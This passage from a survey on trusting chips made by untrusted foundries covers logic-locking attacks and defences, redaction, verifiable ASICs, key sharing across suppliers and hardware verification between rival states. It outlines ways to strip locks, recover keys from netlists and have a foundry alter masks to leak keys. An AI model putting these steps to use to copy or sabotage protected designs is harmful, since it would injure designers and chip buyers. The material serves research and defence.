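Suppose each of Anti-SAT's two blocks has ten inputs and is built from a plain AND. One block outputs 1 for one of the 1,024 input patterns, and the other outputs 1 for the remaining 1,023. Their skews are about −0.499 and +0.499. The two signals meet at an AND gate, where the difference between their skews is almost 1, the largest possible value. The attacker calculates this difference for every gate and replaces the output of the gate with the largest difference with a constant 0. This disables the lock, and the attacker doesn't need a working chip to do it. A larger block gives better protection against the SAT attack, but its more extreme skew makes it easier to find.

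An attacker who has a working chip can also leave the lock in place and correct the few outputs that a wrong key corrupts, as in the last step of the bit-flipping attack.

The foundry would have to pay for new masks to sell chips without the lock, but someone who wants to study or copy the design needs only the netlist with the lock removed.

Some locks add extra states to a chip's control circuit, so that the chip starts in a dummy mode and leaves it only after receiving the right sequence of inputs. Shamsi and colleagues report that most of these locks may not withstand even an attacker without an oracle. Tehranipoor (2023), in *Hardware Intellectual Property (IP) Protection Through Provably Secure State-Space Obfuscation*, wrote that all locking methods from the previous ten years had "turned out to be breakable". Tehranipoor was developing an additional defence and so had a reason to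 stress the failures, but the published attacks largely support the claim.

### Stripping part of the function

Removing the lock works because the original circuit is intact behind it. Stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL) changes the circuit itself to give wrong outputs for certain secret inputs. A separate restore unit corrects those outputs if it has the right key. A foundry that cuts out the restore unit is left with a faulty design.

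For example, suppose a circuit has three inputs and the secret pattern is 101. The stripped circuit inverts its output for 101, and the restore unit inverts the output whenever the input equals the key. With the correct key, 101, the two inversions cancel. If the key is 110 instead, the chip gives the wrong output for inputs 101 and 110.

The designer has to choose how many inputs to corrupt. If only one secret pattern of 64 input bits is corrupted, an attacker who removes the restore unit gets a circuit that fails as rarely as a 64-bit SARLock chip with the wrong key. A common variant corrupts every input that differs from the secret pattern in exactly $h$ bits, which is about 10 percent of all inputs when $h$ = 32. But Koushanfar and colleagues note that SFLL, like earlier locks, becomes less resistant to the SAT attack as errors become more frequent.

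SFLL can also give its secret away. The stripped circuit needs some logic to recognise the secret inputs, and that logic is in the layout. In the three-input example, it could be a group of gates that computes

$$a \wedge \overline{b} \wedge c$$

This group of gates outputs 1 only for the input 101. Anyone who finds the group can read the key from it, because a plain input means 1 and an inverted input means 0. Design software mixes these gates with the rest of the circuit, so they may no longer look like a separate group. The FALL attack (functional analysis attacks on logic locking) therefore searches the netlist for parts that behave like this group, whatever gates they contain. In its inventors' tests, about 90 percent of the successful attempts needed no working chip.

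Koushanfar and colleagues responded with a version called SFLL-rem, which removes logic instead of adding a recogniser. The designer picks a wire, treats it as stuck at 0 or 1, and simplifies the circuit to match. The inputs whose output changes become the secret inputs. The researchers report that SFLL-rem survived a locking contest in 2019. But Tehranipoor considers locks that corrupt a circuit and then correct it "fundamentally vulnerable" to a different attack, based on the smallest combinations of input values that make an output 1.

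Newer variants have had similar problems. SCONE, from 2025, adds extra inputs to an SFLL-style lock, each the XOR of some original inputs. Its designers argued that adding $m$ inputs to the original $n$ raises the number of possible inputs from $2^n$ to $2^{n+m}$. But in *Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, Saha, Nabeel and colleagues (2026) point out that the original inputs determine the extra ones, so the number stays at $2^n$. For example, if a circuit has inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the lock adds $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $x_2 \oplus x_3$, only eight of the 32 combinations of five bits can occur.

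Researchers recovered the encoding from the netlist in every test where it was part of the chip, including one on an ARM Cortex-M0 processor. This does not reveal the key, but it removes the extra protection SCONE was supposed to provide. They suggest a non-linear encoding, which resisted the attacks they tried.

### Guessing the key from traces in the netlist

Ordinary key gates have a different weakness. After a designer inserts them, software optimises the netlist again, which should hide whether each gate was originally an XOR or an XNOR. *Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) explains that these changes are predictable and local to each key gate. An attacker can use the same software to lock other circuits with known keys, then train a model to recognise the results.

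Random guessing gets half of the key bits right, so the early success rates should be judged against 50 percent. Chakraborty and colleagues report that an attack called SAIL recovered up to 94 percent of the bits when the software had changed one level of logic, but only about 49 percent when it had changed three. Another attack locks the circuit again with different guesses and looks for the closest match. It got about 65 percent right, modestly better than chance.

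SCOPE requires no training. It sets a key bit first to 0 and then to 1, runs the design software each time, and compares the resulting circuits. The wrong value often makes some gates redundant, so the software deletes them and the circuit shrinks.

Designers tried to remove these clues by using multiplexers as key gates. A multiplexer connects one of two wires to its output, and the key bit determines which one. The gate is the same whether the correct bit is 0 or 1, so the attacker has to work out which wire belongs there. This resembles recovering the missing wires in a split chip, and the MuxLink attack solves it in a similar way, by training a neural network to predict which gates should be connected.

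*HyLock* describes a defence that makes random changes to the gates without changing what the circuit does. Its developers tested MuxLink on DMUX, an existing multiplexer lock, and on their own. These are some of the results for 128-bit keys:

| Circuit | Gates before locking | Bits guessed correctly with DMUX | Bits guessed correctly with HyLock |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1908 | 161 | 116 | 74 |
| b12 | 506 | 117 | 120 |
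| c7552 | 735 | 127 | 106 |
| b14 | 2,264 | 126 | 102 |
| s38417 | 4,688 | 126 | 70 |

DMUX offers poor protection. If an attacker guesses 126 of the 128 key bits correctly, only 8,128 pairs of bits could be wrong, and a foundry could try each correction on a surplus chip. HyLock reduced the share of correct guesses by an average of 17.5 percentage points across 15 circuits and all key lengths. In s38417, the attacker did little better than random guessing, but in b12 HyLock didn't help at all. An attack designed to account for HyLock's random changes might also do better.

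Karn and colleagues went further and encrypted the netlist. They rewrite the circuit using only NAND and NOR gates, represent each gate as a 0 or 1, and encrypt the resulting string with the AES cipher. They then turn the encrypted string back into gates, which gives a circuit with the wrong function. A second circuit corrects its outputs. If $O$ is an original output and $E$ is the encrypted circuit's output, the chip computes

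$$E \oplus (O \oplus E) = O$$

Before the chip combines $E$ with the correction, key bits determine whether it inverts either or both. The researchers report that this resists the learning attacks better than earlier locks and adds less overhead.

The cipher's protection is limited, though, because under these equations a wrong key either inverts an output for every input or leaves it correct for every input. The foundry could simulate the netlist with any key and learn each output's function, apart from whether it is inverted. A single query to a working chip would then show which outputs are inverted. The researchers tested the scheme only against attackers without a working chip.

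Language models have so far mostly helped people build and test locks. According to *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026), one system, LockForge, reads academic papers and writes code for the locks they describe. Another proposes locks and checks them with SAT attacks. There appears to be no published attack in which a language model itself finds the key, but a tool that can rebuild a published lock could also produce training examples for an attacker.

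### Reading the key or altering the chip

Locking research usually assumes that an attacker cannot read the key by probing inside an activated chip. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that this "straightforward attack can quash logic locking". They defended the assumption in 2019, arguing that probing threatens any chip that holds secrets and that protections such as shields over the circuit and tamper-detecting memories already exist.

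Critics of locking, most fully in 2022, replied that the assumption excludes the attacker that locking is meant to stop. A foundry needs probing equipment to find out why chips fail, and it can use the layout to work out where to probe. A locking key is also easier to read than most secrets. A chip can take an encryption key out of protected memory for a moment and then clear it, but a locked circuit needs every key bit for as long as it runs, so protecting the memory still leaves the key exposed on its way to the key gates.

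Anyone who reads the key from one activated chip can unlock all the others, unless each chip needs its own signed message from the designer, as in EPIC. The critics replied that the foundry could change the masks slightly so that the chip's "random" number is always the same. Every altered chip would then generate the same pair of keys, and the designer's message for one would unlock them all.

Foundries routinely repair small defects in masks, so a change like this could cost far less than a new set. The foundry could also make the change after delivering the genuine order, so inspecting the delivered chips would not reveal it. Activating every chip at the designer's own premises would help, because the foundry would never receive an unlocking message. The foundry would then have to read the shared locking key from a finished chip as well as disable the signature check.

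The foundry could also alter the genuine chips so that they leak the key through an output or a test connection after activation. This is riskier because the designer receives the altered chips, which are evidence of the tampering. The alteration is itself a trojan, and the foundry has to find a suitable place for it in a design it may not fully understand.

The critics argued from known laboratory techniques and did not demonstrate the attacks on a locked chip, so the cost and difficulty of the attacks are uncertain. Shields would probably raise both. But the foundry also makes the shields and sensors, and could weaken them in the chips it keeps. No published reply seems to deal with this problem.

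The critics still saw some value in locking. A single dishonest employee would struggle to carry out all these steps, and a thief who intercepts the layout of a military chip may never get hold of a finished one. A large foundry would also risk its reputation and its other customers, but that deterrent relies on the foundry's incentives and would exist without the lock.

Logic locking can also create a new weakness. *The Impact of Logic Locking on Confidentiality* (2025) cites an inspection of the logic-locked processor MiGV that found incorrect locking keys could make the chip leak sensitive data, such as encryption keys. Designers therefore have to check how a chip behaves with incorrect locking keys as well as with the correct one.

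### What researchers have proved

Some locks have security proofs, but these cover only particular attacks. Finding the exact key to a point-function lock provably takes a huge number of queries, but an attacker can instead remove the lock or use an almost correct key.

Tehranipoor's defence, the dynamically obfuscated scan chain (DOSC), protects the scan chain on which the SAT attack relies. It scrambles the test data with a pseudo-random sequence generated from a secret seed. In tests on a circuit with about 5,000 gates, an attack took 27 minutes with a 6-bit DOSC key and 4.5 days with a 16-bit key. With a 32-bit key, the attack had not finished after ten days. DOSC increased the area by less than 1 percent.

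Tehranipoor calls DOSC "unbreakable" and says there is a mathematical proof of its strength, but the argument is an estimate based on how solvers tend to behave on formulas of a certain density. The same report calls the complexity of such problems an open question. The seed is also stored in the chip, so DOSC depends on protected memory, as the underlying lock does.

A much stronger definition of security would require the layout to reveal nothing about the design except its size. In symbols, if $L(C)$ is the layout for a circuit $C$, then

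$$L(C_1) = L(C_2)$$

for any two circuits of the same size. A universal circuit achieves this. It can imitate any circuit up to a certain size once someone loads the right program, so the foundry makes the same layout for every customer. No analysis of that layout can recover a program that the foundry has never had.

This protection requires a much larger circuit. The number of gates in a universal circuit grows in proportion to $n \log n$, where $n$ is the size of the circuit it imitates. For a million gates, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so the universal circuit would be about 20 times as large, before counting constant factors. *Logic Locking Connecting Theory and Practice* (2022) found that building one directly as a chip significantly increases power use and area and reduces performance. It turned to embedded FPGAs instead, but warned that an FPGA with N logic blocks is not a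 universal circuit for N blocks, because its wiring limits which blocks can be connected, so the guarantee does not automatically apply.

Even if a chip is locked using a universal circuit, an attacker who has a working copy can learn some functions by testing it. If a circuit has 20 inputs and no memory, the attacker can try all 1,048,576 input combinations and record the outputs. No lock can prevent this, however well it hides the key. Larger circuits have too many inputs for a complete list, but some are regular enough that an attacker can infer the remaining outputs from a few examples.

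Another approach relies on the strength of an established cipher. Saha, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty describe LoPher, which builds a circuit's gates out of components of a block cipher, in *Systematic Design and Efficient Automated Implementation of Logic Locking*. They know of no successful attack on it. This is encouraging, but it is the designers' own assessment, and even a well-regarded cipher doesn't protect against someone who can read the key from the chip.

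### Programming the sensitive logic after manufacture

In redaction, the designer replaces sensitive logic in the layout with a block of programmable logic. The block is often an embedded FPGA, a small programmable area inside an otherwise ordinary chip. *Exploring eFPGA-based Redaction for IP Protection* (2021) describes how the foundry makes the chip without the configuration data, which the designer loads later.

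A foundry can easily see where the missing logic belongs. *Not All Fabrics Are Created Equal* (2021) notes that the regular structure of an embedded FPGA distinguishes it from the rest of the design. The foundry can also see which signals enter and leave the block, and may guess part of its purpose from them. *CIPHR* (2026) argues that earlier research on redaction tested only attacks that use a working chip. Redaction is therefore less well tested than it may appear for a first production batch, when no working chip is available yet.

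An attacker who has a working chip can try to reach the block through the scan chain and solve for its configuration. This is much harder than finding an ordinary locking key, because the block could implement an enormous number of functions. *ARIANNA* (2025) says that the published attacks all need some access to the scan chain, and that designers could stop them by blowing fuses after testing or by using a protected scan chain.

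Programmable logic adds overhead, so designers redact only small parts of a chip. *Hardware Redaction via Designer-Directed Fine-Grained eFPGA Insertion* reports "moderate" overheads for hiding the control path of a RISC-V processor and a circuit that generates GPS codes. *NuRedact* (2026) shapes the programmable block to fit the logic it replaces, which makes the block up to nine times smaller in area than a standard embedded FPGA.

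TRAP (transistor-level programming) applies the same idea to individual transistors. *Design Obfuscation through Selective Post-Fabrication Transistor-Level Programming* proposed it to hide sensitive parts of a design. The configuration switches transistors on or off to connect them into gates, and a wrong configuration may not produce a logic circuit at all.

Ordinary SAT attacks do not work on TRAP, because they assume that every signal is 0 or 1 and flows in a known direction. In TRAP a wire can also be disconnected, and current can flow either way. Fowler, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *A TRAP for SAT*, extended the attack with variables for direction and for whether anything is driving the wire. They then measured how long it took to find a working configuration:

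| Hidden function | Inputs | One TRAP unit (177 key bits) | Four units (708 key bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAND gate | 2 | 24 seconds | 7 minutes |
| NOR gate | 3 | 4 minutes | 10.5 hours |
| AND-OR-invert gate | 4 | 43 hours | Stopped after 189 days |
| c17 (six NAND gates) | 5 | Not tested | Stopped after almost 100 days |

The researchers conclude that TRAP resists SAT attacks for all but the simplest functions. They developed TRAP themselves, but they published their attack software, so others can check the result. They expect that better ways of writing the formulas would make little difference, which is plausible but unproved.

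The times in the table do not show how long the function would remain secret. The study assumes that the attacker can reach the block's inputs and outputs directly. A circuit with five inputs has only 32 input combinations, so the attacker could record every output in 32 queries. Anyone with the software that programs TRAP could then create a configuration with the same function and load it into surplus chips. TRAP can protect only functions with too many input combinations to record in this way, and the study did not test any.

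TRAP also makes a chip harder to test. Jain, Broadfoot and colleagues found in *Testing a Transistor-Level Programmable Fabric* that commercial software for generating tests cannot handle TRAP's two-way transistors. Logic tests cannot detect some defects, so engineers have to find them by measuring the current the chip draws while idle.

Redaction does not solve the problem of physical access, since an activated chip has to contain its configuration. Its main advantage over locking is in the first batch. The foundry receives none of the sensitive logic, rather than a locked version of it, and so has much less information for placing a targeted trojan there. It could still sabotage the programmable block itself or the ordinary circuits around it.

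### Use by industry and government

Research funding and software for locking are easier to find than products that rely on it. Chakraborty and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mentor Graphics, a large supplier of chip design software, had launched a framework called TrustChain that supports locking. Caspia Technologies has licensed DOSC and includes it in a product for protecting designs from untrusted foundries. Designers have also applied locking to a complete processor, MiGV.

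DARPA has funded several of these methods, including SFLL from 2018 to 2019 and DOSC from 2018 to 2022. Mohan, Atli and Mai developed redaction at Carnegie Mellon under another DARPA programme, Obfuscated Manufacturing for GPS, and describe it in *Hardware Redaction via Fine-Grained eFPGA*. The M-Code receiver programme proposed a related approach, loading the military features after manufacture, but nothing in the public record shows that its chips contain DARPA's technology.

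A test firm needs to check that a locked chip works, but giving it the key would expose the secret to another company. Tehranipoor's team created dummy keys that do not unlock the chip but still allow tests to find defects. Eight were enough to detect 99.95 percent of the modelled faults in a GPS circuit. A designer could therefore use an untrusted test firm, but the foundry would still have other ways to get the real key.

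## Getting reliable results from chips that no one fully trusts

Split manufacturing and logic locking are meant to keep the factory from understanding the design. Other methods let the factory see the whole design and instead limit what a bad chip can do. A slow, trusted chip can check a fast chip's results. Chips from several suppliers can each hold part of a secret key. A system can also run the same task on chips from different makers and stop if the results disagree. The second and third methods need at least one honest supplier, so their protection depends on how independent the suppliers are.

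### Checking a fast chip with a slow one

In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues proposed pairing two chips. An advanced, untrusted foundry makes the fast one, called the prover, which does the computation. A trusted plant with older equipment makes the slow one, called the verifier. The prover must supply a proof that each result is correct. If the proof fails, the verifier rejects the result and can trigger a fail-safe such as a kill switch.

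This is worthwhile only if the two chips together cost less than a single chip from the old plant doing the whole computation. That is hard to achieve because, in the systems that existed in 2016, producing a proof took at least 100,000 times as much work as the computation. But new chips are far more efficient than old ones. By the researchers' figures, one multiplication of the kind their proofs use takes about 1,000 times as much energy in a 350-nanometre process as in a 45-nanometre one, and the difference is larger still for a 7-nanometre process.

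### One round of the proof

The Zebra system requires the computation to be a layered circuit of additions and multiplications. The numbers are remainders after division by a large prime. The verifier has the inputs and receives the claimed outputs. The proof turns a claim about the outputs into a claim about the layer before them, and so on back to the inputs, where the verifier can check the claim directly.

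Each claim is about a polynomial whose variables can be 0 or 1. The prover claims that the polynomial's values, added up over all combinations of 0s and 1s, come to some total $e$. Each round removes one variable:

1. The prover leaves one variable free, adds up the polynomial over all the others, and gets a function $F$ of the free variable. It sends $F(0)$, $F(1)$ and $F(2)$, which are enough to determine $F$ because it is at most quadratic.
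2. The verifier checks that $F(0) + F(1) = e$.
3. The verifier picks a random number $r$ and sends it to the prover. The new claim is that the remaining sum equals $F(r)$.

Suppose the polynomial has two variables, and its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 3, 5, 2 and 7, so the true total is 17. The simplest polynomial with these values gives $F(t) = 8 + t$, which passes the check because $F(0) + F(1) = 8 + 9 = 17$. If the verifier picks $r = 6$, the new claim is that the remaining sum is $F(6) = 14$.

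A dishonest prover that claims a total of 18 has to send a false function, such as 8 + 2t. This passes the check, since 8 + 10 = 18, but at $r$ = 6 it gives 20 instead of 14. The prover is then committed to another false claim, and the error normally persists until the verifier reaches the inputs and finds it. The prover avoids detection only if $r$ is a point where the true and false functions agree. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, and the researchers' main tests drew $r$ from about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ numbers.

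A circuit with 20 layers of 16,384 gates needs 28 of these rounds per layer. The chance that a wrong output passes the whole proof is less than one in 10¹⁵, however much computing power the prover has. The verifier's work for each layer grows only with the logarithm of the number of gates, so the savings are greatest for wide circuits.

### When the pair beats the old chip

Wahby and colleagues did not have any chips made. They estimated the costs from circuit designs, simulations and a scaling model, assuming a 350-nanometre verifier and a 7-nanometre prover. One of their test cases was the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that is useful in signal processing and some cryptography:

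| Points in the transform | Energy used by the verifier | Energy used by the prover | Compared with the old chip alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.38 mJ | 0.0007 mJ | Worse |
| 1,024 | 2.7 mJ | 0.016 mJ | About equal |
| 8,192 | 17 mJ | 0.22 mJ | 2–3 times better |

The verifier uses nearly all the energy, even though it does much less work, because each operation takes far more energy in the old process. The pair did less well on the chip area needed for a given speed. The second test was multiplication on an elliptic curve, a common step in cryptography. There, the pair was about twice as good as the old chip when it did several hundred multiplications in parallel.

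The approach is useful only when the technology gap between the two plants is more than a decade and the computation involves tens of thousands of operations that are naturally additions and multiplications. Ordinary programs, which work on fixed-width integers and make many comparisons, would need an unrealistic number of parallel copies. Even when the pair of chips does better than a trusted chip alone, it costs orders of magnitude more than using the fast chip without any checks. A customer whose only trusted plant is like Sandia's 350-nanometre line might benefit, but one with access to the accredited 12-nanometre process would probably do better to run the computation there.

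Zebra's evaluation also left out the work of preparing the fresh secret data that the verifier needs for every run, which is more than the work of the computation itself. The researchers assumed that the operator would receive this data on encrypted hard drives. At 10,000 runs per second, a 10-terabyte drive would last about a day. In *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (2017), Wahby, Ji and colleagues called this assumption "preposterous" and presented a successor, Giraffe, that takes the preparation into account. Giraffe spreads this work over many identical copies of a computation and breaks even on energy at about 30 copies. It can handle computations about 500 times larger than Zebra can, but it does less well on manufacturing cost.

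Anyone who relies on the results has to trust the verifier, the secret data prepared for it, and whoever assembles the two chips. They don't have to trust the prover's factory for the results to be correct. The prover could still stop working. It also receives every input, so Wahby and colleagues require the assembler to isolate it from everything except the verifier.

Two rivals could each supply their own verifier. Neither could rely on a proof that used the other's random numbers, because a prover that had the numbers in advance could produce a false proof. The prover would therefore have to complete a separate proof for each verifier. The same verifier can check different computations if it receives different preparatory data.

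### Later proof hardware

Many newer systems attach a proof that anyone can check, usually within seconds, without seeing the private inputs. These proofs suit rivals better than Zebra does, because each rival can check the same proof on its own device. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews 20 hardware designs for producing such proofs. Reported speed-ups over ordinary processors range from 5 times for an early custom chip to more than 1,000 times for some recent ones.

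Speeding up one step of a proof can speed up the whole proof much less. One design in the review made its main step eight times faster but the whole proof at most 1.64 times faster. In *Tailor*, Kuwar, Daftardar and colleagues (2026) replaced a proof accelerator's elliptic-curve arithmetic unit. On average, this made proofs 10.2 times faster in one proof system but only 1.16 times faster in another.

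Proofs are still slow to produce. Xia and colleagues found that proving several AI tasks took between 92 and 11,100 times as long as running them. At the upper end, the proof for one training step of a 7-billion-parameter language model took more than four minutes. Some systems are much faster. The company Attestable reports proving 53 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on a single graphics processor.

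Most of these speed-ups are measured against other ways of producing proofs, so they do not show whether an advanced chip with an old verifier would now beat the old chip on more kinds of computation. They do make it easier to produce proofs on untrusted hardware, since a false proof will almost certainly fail the check. But that hardware handles the private inputs and could leak them.

### Sharing a key among several suppliers

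Proofs of correct results are little help when a chip's main job is to keep a secret. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, describe a system called Myst that divides a cryptographic key among chips from different suppliers. Each chip generates a random number, its share, and the private key is the sum of the shares:

$$x = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$$

The system never puts the shares together. Someone who obtains $x_1$ and $x_2$ still can't work out $x$, because $x_3$ could be any number in the permitted range.

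To create the matching public key, each chip multiplies a public point $G$ on an elliptic curve by its share and publishes the result, $Y_i = x_i G$. The sum of these results is the public key. It is infeasible to compute $x_i$ from $Y_i$. Before revealing its $Y_i$, each chip sends the others a hash, a short fingerprint that commits it to that value. Without this step, a bad chip could wait to see the others' values and then choose its own so that the sum matched a private key it already knew.

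An encrypted message has two parts, $C_1$ and $C_2$. To decrypt it, each chip multiplies $C_1$ by its own share and returns the negative of the result. The computer that requested the decryption adds these answers to $C_2$ and recovers the message $m$:

$$m = C_2 - (x_1 + x_2 + x_3)\,C_1$$

Each honest chip's share stays inside the chip. Every chip must contribute to each signature, and the researchers prove, under a standard type of cryptographic assumption, that nobody can forge a signature if at least one chip is honest.

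The Myst prototype was a circuit board with 120 smart cards in 40 groups of three. The cards in each group came from different manufacturers. A group took 119 milliseconds to decrypt a message and 517 milliseconds to sign one. Both times were less than 1 percent longer than a single card's, because the cards in a group work at the same time. The whole board could do 315 decryptions or 77 signatures per second. Generating a key took 303 milliseconds longer with three cards than with one. The added time is small, but Myst needs three cards to do the work of one.

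Myst is better at keeping the key secret than at keeping the service available. If every chip in a group has to contribute, a single bad one can block the whole group by not contributing. The designers could require only two of the three chips, but then two bad chips could steal the key. Adding more groups doesn't solve this, because each group includes a chip from the same bad supplier.

All the cards also run the same software with the same settings, so an error there could expose every share. Someone who takes over an authorised computer can't extract the key but can make the cards decrypt messages or sign documents. If one company designed all the chips, Myst protects only against the factories. The method wouldn't work for most programs, because it relies on calculations that split neatly into sums, as decryption and signing do here.

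Two rivals could use this arrangement if each supplied a chip. Each would have to trust its own chip, the shared software and its installation, but not the other's chip. Mavroudis and colleagues point out that the key is safe even if every chip is bad, provided the attackers don't work together. Using the key would require both rivals, so either could prevent its use.

### Comparing chips from different makers

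When the task isn't secret, a simpler method is to run it on chips from different makers and stop if the results differ. Engineers already use a version of this against accidental faults. According to Mavroudis and colleagues, the Boeing 777's flight computer repeats its calculations on three processors and takes a majority vote. *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (2021) describes SAFER PATH, a 2012 design that applies the idea to trojans by running the same program on several processors from different vendors.

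If all the chips have to agree, comparing their results catches any wrong result as long as at least one chip is right. This works without knowing what the trojan looks like or what triggers it. The method also works for ordinary programs, which Zebra handles badly, and requires roughly one extra chip for each extra supplier.

Comparing the results of several chips does not catch a chip that gives correct results and secretly transmits its data, for instance by radio. *A CRISPR-Cas-Inspired Mechanism for Detecting Hardware Trojans in FPGA Devices* (2020) lists such leaks among the attacks that remain possible when three versions of a circuit vote on the result. Copying a secret to several chips makes a leak more likely, because any one of them can reveal it. The comparison also can't detect an error that all the chips share.

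Untampered chips have to produce identical results, or the system will stop when nothing is wrong. This is difficult because two processors that add the same decimal numbers in a different order can round them differently. Engineers can remove such differences, but this slows the computation.

A disagreement also doesn't show which chip is wrong. If both chips keep a record of their work, a referee can find the first step where the records differ and repeat only that step. Each comparison halves the range left to search, so a computation with a billion steps needs about 30 comparisons. The referee can be slow, but it has to be trustworthy. Xia and colleagues note that this kind of arrangement needs only one honest provider but doesn't produce a proof that an outsider could check alone.

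A customer with only one make of processor can use a weaker form of comparison. *Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* proposes running two differently written versions of each program segment on the same chip. A trojan that reacts to particular instructions or data may corrupt one version but not the other. A third version can help the program continue correctly. This method works on processors already in use, but a trojan that corrupts the comparison itself would probably defeat it.

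Two rivals could each supply a processor and a device that compares both processors' results. Each would have to trust only its own equipment, and neither could make the other accept a false result. The comparing device can be simple enough for an old plant to make. But both processors need the full input, so the rivals can't use this method for data that one wants to hide from the other. Either rival could also stop the system by giving a wrong answer.

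### Whether the suppliers are independent

Mavroudis and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a group of chips keeps its key safe. If each of $k$ suppliers is compromised independently with probability $p$, then

$$\Pr[\text{secure}] = 1 - p^k$$

With three suppliers and a probability of 0.2 for each, all three are compromised with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The same assumptions give very different risks for other kinds of failure, if the bad chips can cooperate:

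| Suppliers compromised | Probability | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8% | Steal a shared key, or pass off a false result when all the chips must agree |
| At least two | 10.4% | Win a majority vote with a false result |
| At least one | 48.8% | Leak a secret copied to every chip, or block a system that needs all three |

With a single chip, each of these risks would be 20 percent. Dividing a key among three suppliers makes theft 25 times less likely, but giving each a full copy makes it more than twice as likely.

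The value of $p$ is a guess. Mavroudis and colleagues say there is no accepted way to estimate it, and that companies that buy finished chips often don't know how they were made. An error in $p$ matters a lot because the formula multiplies $p$ by itself. If the true value is 0.4 rather than 0.2, the chance that all three suppliers are compromised is 6.4 percent, eight times as high.

The assumption of independence is even more doubtful. Suppose two of the three suppliers have the same owner, who could order both to cheat. They then count as one supplier, and the probability that all three cheat rises from 0.008 to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Ownership can also change later, as it did after the IARPA split-manufacturing trials. *Verifiable ASICs* gives the small number of advanced foundries as a reason to take collusion seriously.

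A shared design tool or purchased block can do more damage, because it may affect every chip at once. Let $q$ be the probability that an attacker has subverted something all the suppliers use. The chance that all of them are compromised is then

$$q + (1-q)\,p^k$$

If $q$ is 0.05 and the other numbers stay the same, the result is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 = 0.0576, about seven times the original figure. Even with ten suppliers, it would be just over 0.05. Therefore, after the first few suppliers, the customer gains more from removing a shared tool or block than from adding another supplier.

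Replacing a shared block may be impractical, but its vendor could provide better evidence about it. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) presents a way to prove that a secret circuit block does exactly what a public specification requires. The proof reveals its own size and the number of gates in the block, but not the design. This method could expose a hidden function in the block, but not a change that a factory makes later.

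Rivals who each supply their own chips have a good reason not to collude, so in that respect they may be more independent than two commercial suppliers. But if both use the same foundry or the same design software, a third party could compromise both chips without either rival's help.

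## Whether rival parties could accept a shared way of making chips

Suppose a state has agreed to dismantle some nuclear warheads, and inspectors from a rival state come to confirm that a sealed container holds a real one. They use a radiation detector with a chip that interprets the readings and turns on a green or red light. Both states have to trust the result, but the host fears that the device will reveal how the warhead works, while the inspectors fear a hidden switch that makes any object pass. Alexander Glaser of Princeton University told Princeton Engineering (2019) that a host who builds the equipment and controls the room can design "a machine that always gives you a green light".

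### What both sides would need

Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, call the host's check certification and the inspectors' check authentication. A chip that has to pass both must meet three requirements:

1. Each side can check the chip's integrity itself, with its own staff and instruments. An assurance from the other side is no help, since that is the side it suspects.
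2. Neither side handles the chip last and alone. Whoever has it alone after the final check could alter it or swap it for another.
3. Checking the chip reveals no protected secret. The secret may be what the chip measures, or how the factory works.

These requirements conflict. Inspectors could check the device most convincingly by taking it home after the inspection and pulling it apart, but by then it may contain the host's secret measurements. According to Kütt and Glaser, no system has ever satisfied both sides. One way around this is to make spare devices and let the inspectors take apart some that have never been near a warhead.

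The chip's design is usually not secret, because both sides need to compare the chip with it.

### Accreditation, splitting and locking

National accreditation fails the first requirement because it rests on one state's clearances. It is still useful for a chip that only one side has to trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, mentions the US Trusted Foundry Program in this role, as a possible source of hardware for the party doing the checking.

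Split manufacturing needs a trusted company to finish the chip. If one rival made the transistors and the other added the upper wiring, the first would struggle to place a targeted trojan, but the second would know the whole circuit and handle the chip last. The rivals could swap roles for half the chips, but each would then finish half of them alone. Even a k-secure layout protects only against the company that makes the transistors.

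Logic locking has a similar problem over who holds the key. If only one rival holds it, the other can't be sure what the circuit does, and if both hold it, the lock hides nothing from either. They could still use a shared lock against a foundry in a third country that neither trusts, but that foundry could attack the lock in all the ways any other foundry could.

### A neutral factory

If the factory is in a neutral country instead, both rivals have to trust its owner. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, betrayed its customers' trust. According to Daily Sabah (2020), it supplied encryption machines to some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, from after the Second World War until the start of this century. Its customers did not know that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, owned it. The two agencies signed their agreement in Munich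 in 1970, DW reports, and rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, adds that the backdoors were already known by 2020, and that only the classified documents with the details were new.

The company's Swiss address made it more useful to the CIA, because governments that would never have bought American machines bought Swiss ones. A neutral chip factory would be an even better target, because both sides of a treaty would rely on it. They could reduce the danger by inspecting the factory and its chips, but then their confidence would come mostly from the inspections, so the factory could be anywhere.

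A neutral location also does little to secure equipment made elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that both sides trust, perhaps in a neutral country, for re-running samples of each other's AI work. Both sides would need confidence that none of the chips' many suppliers had introduced a vulnerability, which could take years of collaboration, according to the report.

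### A jointly inspected factory

The most detailed plan for joint production comes from work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second chip called a guarantee processor. Everything sent to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can sign statements about how the owner has used the AI chip. If someone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and may also destroy the AI chip.

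Rival states would have to believe those signed statements, so they would need to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose several protections for its production:

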